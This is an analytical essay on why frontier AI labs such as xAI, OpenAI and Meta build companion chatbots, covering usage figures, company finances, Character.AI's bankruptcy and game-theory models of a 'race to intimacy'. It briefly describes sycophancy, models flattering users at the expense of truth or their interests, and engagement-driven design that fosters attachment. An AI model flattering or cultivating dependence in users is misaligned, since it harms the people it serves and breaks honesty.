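# Why frontier AI labs build companion products, and what this does to their safety commitments

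## What a companion product is and which AI companies offer one

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners, characters in sexual role-play, or a steady source of emotional support. Small specialist apps made up much of the early market. Some frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have since launched companions or announced plans for them, while others have declined. The best-documented decisions are those of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Microsoft. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it that February (Pearl, *xAI Is Dead. Long Live SpaceXAI*, 2026), but most of the relevant events happened under the old name.

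A companion product is a chatbot or character that a company designs or markets for friendship, romance, sexual role-play or continuing emotional support. A general assistant is a chatbot sold for many tasks, even if some customers treat it as a companion. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report hostile to the industry, the American consumer group Public Citizen similarly separates companions from "companion-like" products, meaning general systems that can sustain the same kind of relationship. Its definition of a companion also requires that human-like interaction be the product's primary use. Outsiders can see how a product is marketed, but its primary use is harder to check because companies publish little about what their users do.

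### Four things that share one name

The clearest examples of companion products are dedicated apps. Luka advertises its app Replika as "The AI companion who cares", and Character.AI once marketed its characters as "AI that feels alive". Public Citizen cites a count by the analytics firm Appfigures, which found at least 337 such products earning revenue worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025. These products need not be sexual, but the founder of one, Nomi, told Fortune (2025) that people who build a platonic relationship with their chatbot might find it turning romantic. He compared this mix of friendship and romance to life with a human partner. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, meant the app to be a good friend, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. But users began to turn it into a romantic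 partner around 2018, as software-generated dialogue replaced scripted lines.

A company can also put a companion character inside a general assistant. The leading example is Ani, a sexualised anime character that xAI added to Grok in July 2025. In an undated App Store review, one enthusiastic user described role-playing with Ani, then having the same character look up information and play chess. This arrangement is hard to regulate or measure because the companion and the assistant share one app, one age rating and one set of traffic figures. Euronews (2025) reported that app stores still rated Grok "Teen" or 12+ after Ani's launch.

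Many users came to treat GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in May 2024, as a friend because of its tone, which users noticed was flirtatious on the first day. The model had no fixed character and was not marketed as a romantic partner. OpenAI has since adjusted this tone in both directions. A November 2025 update made ChatGPT warmer and, in the company's description, more emotionally aware, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). The version for teenagers, launched in August 2026, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) takes this as proof that the company could switch such behaviour off for adults and prefers not to. The launch does seem to show that OpenAI could do so, but it can't establish the company's motive for not doing it.

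A company can allow erotic text without offering a companion product. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. A novelist could use that permission without forming a relationship with the software. Public Citizen cites a 2024 analysis of one million ChatGPT logs in which sexual content was the second most popular use, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited it at the time. The ranking doesn't show how many of those people wanted a partner rather than a story. OpenAI's "adult mode", a plan for erotic conversation with verified adults, was harder to classify, because a warm, conversational assistant with permission to be erotic could easily become a companion in practice.

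### Grief for an assistant

Under the definition above, a chatbot that someone uses for spreadsheets and letters every working day for a year is still a general assistant, even if that person grieves when the vendor withdraws it. People have also mourned cars and houses, so a user's grief doesn't make a product a companion.

Some users treated OpenAI's GPT-4o as a companion. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, many citing lost friendships and romances, and a petition to keep the old model drew almost six thousand signatures. OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then set its retirement for 13 February 2026. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with grieving users. Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother, considered herself married to a ChatGPT persona called Lucian and was working with a human therapist to cut her time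 with it from fifteen hours a day to eight. Another interviewee, a trucking manager, credited his ChatGPT companion with helping him improve his diet, pay off debt and treat his human girlfriend better.

Replika's customers had reacted in much the same way in February 2023, when Luka removed erotic chat. The Decoder reported that some wrote on Reddit of serious damage to their mental health. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) profiled a leatherworker whose three-year attachment to a Replika avatar had gone from friendship to romance to sex. Luka had sold Replika as a companion, while OpenAI had sold a tool that some customers came to treat as one. We therefore can't distinguish a companion product from an assistant by how deeply distressed its users are.

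Some products are hard to classify under this definition, because companies can adapt a product's design to how people already use it. Jones reports that OpenAI took account of users' preference for GPT-4o's "warmth" and built that personality into newer models. A company that preserves a trait because it keeps some customers is making decisions about companionship, whatever it calls the product. But the petitioners also praised GPT-4o for other qualities, and people can enjoy warmth in an assistant without loving it. "General assistant with companion-like design" is probably the most accurate label for GPT-4o.

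### Who has entered, withdrawn or refused

OpenAI's first documented link to companion products was as a supplier to Replika, which in 2020 joined the test phase of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies pay to run its models. In the slides *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika employee Fedorenko gives three reasons for leaving, which are the cost, the lack of direct access to the model for experiments, and the need to comply with OpenAI's terms of use. The Decoder suggests that limits on sexual content may have contributed, but the slides do not specify which terms were a problem. Replika moved to a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that anyone could download, and trained it itself.

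xAI has gone further into companion products than any other frontier lab. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for families, listed AI companions among Grok's features in January 2026. Meta offered companion characters on Facebook and Instagram when Public Citizen surveyed the field in late 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promoted AI "friends" as an answer to loneliness.

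OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely on 26 March 2026, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported. It had already delayed the feature twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic requests, according to a Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI therefore never gave ChatGPT users open access to the erotic content it had permitted in its Model Spec in 2025.

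Anthropic has most clearly refused to offer a companion product. It states in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that it did not design Claude for emotional support, that it trains the model to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, and that its usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content. Google markets customised versions of its Gemini chatbot, called Gems, as practical helpers such as a career coach or coding assistant. In 2023, The Decoder described Google and Microsoft as taking great care to keep their chatbots from seeming like sentient beings or personalities.

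By March 2026, large technology companies were generally retreating from AI pornography, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Their retreat from sexual material is weak evidence that they are also retreating from companionship, since OpenAI made ChatGPT's tone warmer four months before it dropped adult mode.

| Date | Company | What happened | Source |
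|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Luka, OpenAI | Replika joins the test phase of OpenAI's API | Fedorenko |
| About 2021 | Luka | Replika leaves OpenAI's API for its own model | Fedorenko |
| February 2023 | Luka | Replika removes erotic chat | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Model Spec allows written erotica in some contexts | Nolan |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Restates that Claude is not a companion and bars explicit content | Anthropic |
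| July 2025 | xAI | Launches Grok companions, including Ani | Euronews |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Replaces GPT-4o, then restores it for paying users | Public Citizen |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Announces erotica for verified adults | Nolan |
| Late 2025 | Meta | Has companion characters on Facebook and Instagram | Public Citizen |
| January 2026 | xAI | Grok still offers companions | Common Sense Media |
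| February 2026 | OpenAI | Retires GPT-4o | Jones |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Shelves adult mode | The Next Web |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Launches a teen ChatGPT that may not profess feelings | Elgan |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Adult mode still has no launch date | A Crítica |

### How common companion use is

Published figures run from under 0.1% to nearly three quarters, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

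Anthropic's 2025 study has the most fully described method. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and Pro accounts and sorted them with Clio, an automated tool that groups conversations without exposing individual ones. It removed requests to write stories, blog posts and other content, as well as any role-play in which the human had sent fewer than four messages. That left 131,484 "affective" conversations, 2.9% of the total, in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role-play for emotional reasons. Most concerned advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

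These numbers describe adults using a product whose maker discourages the behaviour, so they are weak evidence of demand elsewhere. The categories are also imprecise. Anthropic concedes that some conversations labelled as romantic role-play or companionship may have been requests for relationship advice, and that long coaching sessions occasionally turned into companionship.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This category is narrower than companionship because it covers signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. A contented user who chats with a ChatGPT "friend" for ten minutes a night should fall outside it. OpenAI warns that detecting rare behaviour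 means tolerating false positives, and that its estimates may change significantly.

The gap between those two OpenAI figures shows how much the result depends on whether one counts users or messages. Together they imply that the average flagged user sends only a fifth as many flagged messages as the average user sends in total. Even strongly attached people seem to spend much of their time on ChatGPT talking about other things, or at least talking in ways the classifier does not catch.

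Shares of conversations are even harder to convert into shares of people. Suppose a thousand people each hold ten conversations a week, and 50 of the 10,000 conversations, or 0.5%, are for companionship. Those 50 could come from 50 different people, which is 5% of users, or from as few as five people, which is 0.5%. A fifteen-hour exchange like Abbey's might also count as a single conversation. Anthropic did no analysis by user, so nobody can convert its 0.5% into a number of people or compare it with OpenAI's 0.15%.

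Platformer calculated that OpenAI's percentage came to 1.2 million people in October 2025, when OpenAI had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, which would mean about 1.8 million people in any one week if the rate has held steady. Since October 2025, OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, which may have lowered the rate, and made its newer models warmer, which may have raised it.

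Surveys of teenagers give far higher figures. Public Citizen cites a Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17, published in July 2025, in which nearly three quarters had used an AI companion and over half used one at least a few times a month. In another survey, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 42% of school students reported that they or a friend used AI for mental health support, as a friend or to escape from real life. These surveys show that many teenagers have tried such products, but they can't show how many depend on them. The first survey's "ever used" figure includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, and the second survey can count the same user several times if several classmates report them.

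The only estimate for Grok comes from two unnamed people who recently worked at xAI. They estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual material made up well over half of its traffic, according to a report by The Information quoted in Gruber (2026). Grok's models were producing 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing as reported by Herald Corp. Companion chat could be a small or large part of the adult traffic.

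Averages also don't show how the heaviest users fare. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more often.

### How companies measure and adjust these products

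An engagement metric, such as daily active users, measures how often or how long people use a product. Musk championed one called "user active seconds", which tracks time spent conversing with Grok, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product, then compares the users' behavior on a measure it picked beforehand to decide which version wins.

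Replika's engineers judged competing models by the share of replies that users upvoted, Fedorenko explains. They then trained their own model on old OpenAI-generated replies that had earned upvotes, and it scored higher than OpenAI's model.

That kind of training can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Anthropic researchers have attributed it to training on human ratings, because people like agreement and rate it highly. Other researchers have seen it in models before any such training, as Public Citizen notes, so ratings are probably not the only cause.

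Age prediction software estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are a minor, in place of an identity check. OpenAI told Nolan that its system would give anyone of uncertain age the under-18 version of ChatGPT and let adults prove their age to leave it. Such software can mistakenly let a child see adult material or make an adult prove their age to see it. Replika had no such system in early 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. To open an account, a user had to give a name, an email address and a gender.

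## Commercial pressure: revenue, retention and investors

An AI company has to pay for its computers, keep users who can leave at any time, and persuade investors that it will grow. It can also see from app rankings and its own logs that many people want companions. Each of these four pressures can lead a company to build a companion product in a different way. Securities filings and court papers document the finances fairly well but rarely show why an executive approved a particular character, so the link between a pressure and a product is mostly inferred.

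### The cost of computing

xAI's costs are unusually visible because its new owner, SpaceX, sold shares to the public in 2026. In May, SpaceX filed an S-1, the document that an American company must publish before such a sale, and reported in it that its AI segment lost $6.36 billion from operations in 2025. The segment's revenue that year was $3.2 billion, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). In 2024 it had lost $1.56 billion on revenue of $2.62 billion.

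SpaceX's AI segment includes the social network X as well as xAI, although press reports have treated this loss as xAI's. Much of the segment's revenue comes from advertising on X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the segment, without X's older advertising business, at 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. SpaceX's total revenue was $18.67 billion, so that share is about $1.25 billion, and the remaining revenue in the segment, nearly $2 billion, comes from advertising on X. The $1.25 billion also includes X's subscriptions and data sales, so Grok must have earned less.

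The size of the loss depends on what is included. About $3.57 billion of it was depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of past purchases over several years, and another $1.06 billion was share-based pay. Without those items and a restructuring charge, the segment lost $1.24 billion. That figure excludes the $12.7 billion SpaceX spent on data centres and other long-lived assets for AI in 2025. Adding the two gives a cash shortfall of about $14 billion, which matches Morningstar's figure. SpaceX spent a further $7.7 billion on such assets in the first three months of 2026.

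Costs on this scale give a company a reason to try almost any product that people might pay for. A new product can also be cheap to try, because the company has already bought the machines. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it had computing capacity it wasn't using. If xAI also had spare capacity when it launched Ani in July 2025, running the character would have added little to its bills.

SpaceX has since begun to earn much more from leasing computing capacity than from companions. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from it for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SiliconANGLE reported that such agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, when the segment's operating loss fell to $1.26 billion from $2.47 billion in the first. By the third quarter the segment's revenue had reached $7.6 billion, and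 *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) credits computing leases and the purchase of the coding company Cursor as well as Grok. The $6.4 billion loss is therefore a fair measure of the pressure on xAI in the year it launched Ani, but it no longer describes the business.

### What a million companion subscribers would bring

A companion sold for $30 a month would bring in $360 million a year from one million subscribers, before costs. SpaceX would have needed almost 18 million subscribers at that price to cover its AI segment's operating loss for 2025.

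That would be about 15% of the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features each month in early 2026. At that time, only about 1.9 million people paid for a SuperGrok plan, according to Social Media Today, or 1.6% of Grok's monthly users. Another 4.4 million paid for X Premium. Subscription revenue from X and Grok together rose by $365 million in 2025, roughly what one million people would pay in a year at $30 a month.

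The calculation also makes companions look more profitable than they would be, because it ignores the cost of serving subscribers. If computing, app-store commissions and customer support took half of each payment, SpaceX would have needed 35 million subscribers. People who talk to a character for hours a day would probably cost more to serve than the average customer.

OpenAI's finances are less well documented because the available figures come from press reports rather than a securities filing. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A million companion subscribers would add about 0.7% to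 $50 billion of revenue.

| Amount to match | Size | Subscribers needed at $30 a month | Source of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX AI segment's 2025 loss, without depreciation, share pay and restructuring | $1.24 billion | 3.4 million | SpaceX |
| Its full operating loss for 2025 | $6.36 billion | 17.7 million | SpaceX |
| Its 2025 cash shortfall, including capital spending | $14 billion | 39 million | SpaceX |
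| A year of Anthropic's rent | $15 billion | 42 million | SpaceX |
| OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | 121 million, paying for that quarter | The Next Web |

Companion subscriptions could be a good business for a small company, but the revenue is too small to cover a frontier lab's computing costs unless far more people subscribe than now pay for Grok. A lab that expects companions to eliminate its losses has probably miscalculated, though it might still want them for other reasons.

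### Keeping users who can leave

Users can switch chatbots in a minute, usually without paying. A company can try to keep them by offering a better model, but a rival may soon match it. A personality that someone has grown fond of, or a year of shared conversations, is harder to copy. Character.AI announced the sale of its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and promised existing users that they would keep their characters and chat histories.

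OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 is the clearest known case of commercial pressure changing a product. Fear of cancelled subscriptions could explain why the company restored the model only for paying users, but so could the expense of running an old model for everyone. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

A rough calculation shows why retention could matter more to OpenAI than selling companions. Annualised revenue of $50 billion across 1.2 billion weekly users is about $42 per user a year. If OpenAI kept an extra 1% of its users, or 12 million people, each bringing in the average amount, it would keep about $500 million a year, which is more than it would earn from a million companion subscribers.

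The average overstates what keeping a user is worth, because it includes money from businesses and because most people about to leave probably pay nothing. If each of them were worth only a quarter of the average, OpenAI would have to keep nearly 3% more of its users to match the $360 million, which is still a modest change. A warmer tone also reaches every user at once, while a companion subscription needs a million buyers.

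Small changes in monthly retention also add up. A service that loses 5% of its users each month still has 54% of its original users after a year. If it cuts the monthly loss to 4%, it keeps 61%. On a base of 1.2 billion, the difference is 87 million people. These rates are only illustrations, but this compounding is why a product team might care about a change to the model's tone that moves retention by a fraction of a percentage point.

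This gives the maker of a general assistant a stronger commercial reason to make the assistant likeable than to sell a separate AI girlfriend or boyfriend. The decisions with the most money at stake may therefore be adjustments to tone that look minor and attract much less attention than the launch of an anime character. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that warmth keeps users from leaving. Users' protests over GPT-4o suggest that it does for some, but a few thousand signatures are very little evidence about a billion people.

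### Investors before a share sale

Companies that plan to sell shares need to convince buyers that they will be much larger in a few years. SpaceX sought a valuation of up to $1.75 trillion after a year with a net loss of $4.9 billion, and Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) argued that the sale depended more on expected growth than on the existing business. Most of that expected growth was in AI. Morningstar found that SpaceX attributed 93% of its claimed $28.5 trillion market to AI, even though AI, excluding X's advertising, brought in little of its revenue.

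A company with little current revenue has to rely more on user numbers to persuade investors. SpaceX told investors that Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users, including the 117 million who used Grok's AI features. Someone who opens Grok every evening to flirt with Ani counts the same in that total as someone who asks it to check a fact. A companion product could therefore help a company's case to investors even if the product never made a profit.

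There is no direct evidence that xAI had this in mind. It launched Ani seven months before SpaceX bought it and ten months before the S-1. xAI's managers may have wanted growth for many reasons, including to satisfy the investors it had as a private company.

Investors can also discourage a company from building companions, as some of OpenAI's did when they objected to erotica. They may worry about lawsuits, regulators or the effect on business customers. Both growth and caution become more urgent before a share sale, since a popular new feature raises the user count but a scandal could spoil the sale. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, according to Fortune, and OpenAI was considering its own sale earlier in the year, so SpaceX is unlikely to be the only company facing these pressures.

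### Demand that everyone can see

Executives can see that companions are popular from the hundreds of specialist apps that already earn revenue, or from the time people spend on them. Few consumer apps hold people for as long as Character.AI does. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told a bankruptcy court that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

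Demand like this makes a companion look like a fairly safe experiment. Small companies have already shown that people will use the product, and a frontier lab can offer a better model to more users from the first day. xAI added Ani to an app that people had already installed, so it didn't have to build a new audience.

But a free product's popularity is a poor guide to what people will pay. Character.AI's subscription cost $9.99 a month, according to a legal filing by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania against the company. Its subscription revenue in August 2026 was $2.8 million, which implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of its monthly users, if all of them paid full price. Discounts or app-store commissions would make the true number somewhat higher, but the vast majority of users still paid nothing.

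### Which business models reward time spent

Companies that charge a flat monthly subscription have reason to want heavy use, even though an extra hour of conversation brings in no extra money and adds to their computing costs. Subscribers who use a service every day are less likely to cancel, and free users who do so are more likely to run into the limits of the free version. Character.AI's paid plan was aimed at heavy users. According to Pennsylvania's filing, it gave subscribers priority access, shorter delays and a way past the waiting rooms. Someone who chats for two hours a day has more reason to buy those benefits than someone who visits once a week.

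Advertising rewards time spent in the app far more directly, since the company can show more advertisements the longer people stay. Character.AI began selling in-app advertising in mid-2025, and its monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. A company that depends on advertising also has less reason to mind if most of its users never pay. Anthropic has refused to put advertising in Claude. In-app purchases, which Character.AI added in early 2026, reward a company for making people want extras, so they can also give it a reason to encourage attachment.

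Business customers usually pay for staff accounts, computing capacity or the amount of text a model processes. Labs that charge by volume earn more when customers use the model more, but the customers see the bill and have good reason to cut waste. An insurer that pays for a claims assistant, for example, doesn't want its staff to spend two hours a day confiding in it. Even xAI's owner has moved toward business customers, with the computing leases and the $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool for programmers.

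Anthropic shows that a frontier lab can grow quickly without companion products. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year*, it reportedly expected revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. These figures were a forecast, and other labs might not be able to repeat Anthropic's success with other products. Still, its growth makes it hard to argue that the cost of frontier models forces labs to build companions.

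Most of these companies have several sources of revenue, so one can't infer the incentives behind a product from the company's total revenue. A lab might earn most of its money from businesses and still judge its consumer team by daily use. Meta and Google can also pay for chatbots with revenue from advertising they sell elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports this last argument from the journalist Jason Koebler, who contrasts Character.AI with such companies and with labs that can keep raising money.

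### Character.AI's heavy use and small revenue

Character.AI is the best available test of whether the time users spend turns into money, because it sold little besides conversations with characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023, when it raised $150 million. By early 2024 it had 20 million monthly users, who averaged 75 minutes a day on it, according to Sacra's *Character AI*. That average had risen to 120 minutes by the time of the bankruptcy.

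The number of users, by contrast, seems to have fallen. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in a January complaint that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, while Adams put the figure at about 12 million in October. In the meantime, the company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, which may explain some of the fall. But Kentucky may have relied on an older figure, and Rijo points out that Adams did not say when the company had measured its users or the time they spent.

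Character.AI's revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, or about 44 cents per monthly user. If all 12 million users spent two hours a day on the app, the company earned less than one cent per hour of use. The two-hour average probably covers only the days on which people opened the app, so the true rate would be higher. Even with a quarter as many hours, it would be about three cents.

Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI cut its computing spending from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025, and the figures for January to August 2026 come to about $7 million a month. The company saved money by renting cheaper chips and by adapting models that anyone can download instead of training its own. It also introduced advertising and in-app purchases over the same period. Koebler (2026) argues in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that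 such changes made the product worse without saving the business. In August the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

A frontier lab would start from a better position than Character.AI because it already has models, data centres and paying customers. It could add a companion to an existing subscription and would need only enough extra revenue to cover the cost of the extra use. Character.AI's failure is therefore strong evidence that heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit, but weaker evidence that xAI loses money on Ani. SpaceX doesn't report companion revenue separately.

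### Lawsuits or weak revenue

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The families of several teenagers had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots led their children to harm or kill themselves, and some states were investigating or suing it. In court, the company gave its high costs as the first reason, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

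The accounts suggest that the company would have lost money even if no one had sued it. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, over $4 million less than those two costs alone. All its other spending, including marketing, rent and lawyers, must have come to between $4 million and $5 million in August. Even if all of that had gone on legal costs, it would explain only about half the loss. Koebler reports that the company conceded that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

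Rijo reports, citing Adams's declaration, that the lawsuits and regulators also put off investors, whom the company needs because it loses money every month. Excluding under-18s from open-ended chat presumably lost it some users and advertising. But revenue kept rising afterwards, and August 2026 was a record month for subscriptions, so the loss of teenagers can't be the main reason revenue was low.

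The company also filed before its money ran out. Rijo reported in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026) that it still had $59.4 million in cash. That would have lasted about seven months at the rate it was losing money. The early filing is consistent with the company seeing no prospect of raising more. OpenAI loses far more in a week than Character.AI lost in a year, but it keeps operating because investors continue to fund it.

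The sale price suggests that the business was weak. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered just over $32 million for the platform, about 3% of its 2023 valuation. Only $24.7 million of this was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The deal covered 21 million user accounts, so the full offer was about $1.50 per account. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

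Bankruptcy sales often leave old legal claims with the failed company. If this sale does, Character.AI's past lawsuits should have had little effect on the price the buyer would pay. The risk of new lawsuits would still lower the price, as would the departure of most of the staff to Disney and a hurried auction. On balance, Character.AI probably needed rescuing because its computing costs were high and its revenue was low, and the lawsuits do more to explain the lack of a rescuer.

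## Rivalry: when one company's entry draws in another

Companion subscriptions would add little to a frontier lab's revenue, but a lab might still launch a companion for fear of losing users to a competitor that has one. In Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the industry, describes a "race to intimacy" among AI companies. A simple game-theory model shows when such a race would draw a company in.

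### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each earn 6 units of profit from their general assistants. If only one launches a companion, it takes 2 units from the other because some users move. If both launch one, neither takes anything from the other. Launching a companion costs a company c, its expected legal liability and lost reputation. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

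| | B stays out | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 6, 6 | 4, 8 − c |
| **A enters** | 8 − c, 4 | 6 − c, 6 − c |

Say c is 1. If B stays out, A earns 7 by entering and 6 by staying out. If B enters, A earns 5 by entering and 4 by staying out. A does better by entering in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore enter and earn 5 each, though they would have earned 6 each if both had stayed out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever c is between 0 and 2. If c is 3, entering always leaves a company 1 unit worse off, so both stay out.

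Entering changes A's profit by 2 − c whatever B does, so B's entry doesn't draw A in here. A would have entered anyway. A rival's entry can change a company's decision only if the company would lose more by staying out than it would gain by going first. Suppose a lone entrant still gains 2 but its competitor loses 3, perhaps because the users who leave were worth more to their old company than to their new one. If c is 2.5, neither company wants to go first, since that would cut its profit from 6 to 5.5. But if one enters anyway, through recklessness or error, the other will follow, because it earns 3.5 by entering and only 3 by staying out.

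Both versions assume that companion products only move existing customers between companies. If the products also bring in new customers worth more than c to each company, both companies gain by entering and face no dilemma, although their users may still come to harm.

### Why one company enters and another refuses

The cost of entry probably differs between companies. Let c be 1 for A and 3 for B. A enters and earns 7. B earns 4 by staying out and would earn 3 by following, so it stays out. Staying out can therefore be the better commercial choice for B even if it loses customers to A's companion. Someone who saw only the two decisions couldn't tell whether B stayed out because it had stronger principles or because entry would cost it more.

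One reason for the difference is that the labs have different customers. Government and business buyers tend to be more averse to risk, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, so a lab that depends on them has more to lose from a scandal. Labs also differ in how much they could gain. xAI has claimed in a lawsuit that OpenAI has more than 80% of the chatbot market, as Conger reports. A company in xAI's position could gain far more users than it could lose.

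SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended share-sale filing, suggests what c consists of. It warns that Grok's less restrained modes could bring lawsuits, a backlash from advertisers and limits on where the company can sell its products. It also says that regulators have already cut off access to some markets, that app stores could remove the company's apps, and that the US Federal Trade Commission is examining how companies tested chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

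Estimating c is much harder. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses by December 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is more than the $360 million a year that a million companion subscribers would pay at $30 a month. But only part of the reserve may relate to Grok, and the complaints about Grok concern sexualised images rather than Ani.

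### What published models of AI races assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0.

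When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the width of the range of possible capabilities. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level (the chance that the winner avoids disaster) and e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

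Unlike this race, the companion market has no single winner, because several companies can sell companions at once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and his co-authors give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. But a lawsuit over a companion falls mainly on the company that made it. The model in *To regulate or not* (2019) is closer to the companion market in this respect, because only the developers that ignore safety bear the risk.

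Whether the risk of a scandal deters entry depends on which companies the scandal hurts. Suppose both companies in the game lose c if either one enters, for instance because legislators react to a scandal by restricting all chatbots. Once B has entered, A earns 6 − c by following and 4 − c by staying out, so it follows however large c is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the race to build human-level AI, in which a shared catastrophe does not deter the players, whatever its size. Companion scandals cause both shared losses and losses that fall only on the entrant. Once a competitor has entered, only the entrant's own losses give a company a reason to stay out.

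Companies that can watch each other and adjust over time may do better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race when the risk of a shared disaster is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint is harder if the firms can hide their progress from each other. By the same logic, a truce over companions would be easier to keep than a truce over tone, because rivals can see an anime character in an app but can't easily detect a small change to a model's warmth.

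In 2019, OpenAI published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked there. OpenAI said at the time that competition could cause AI companies to invest too little in safety. The paper identifies five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from taking advantage of others, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

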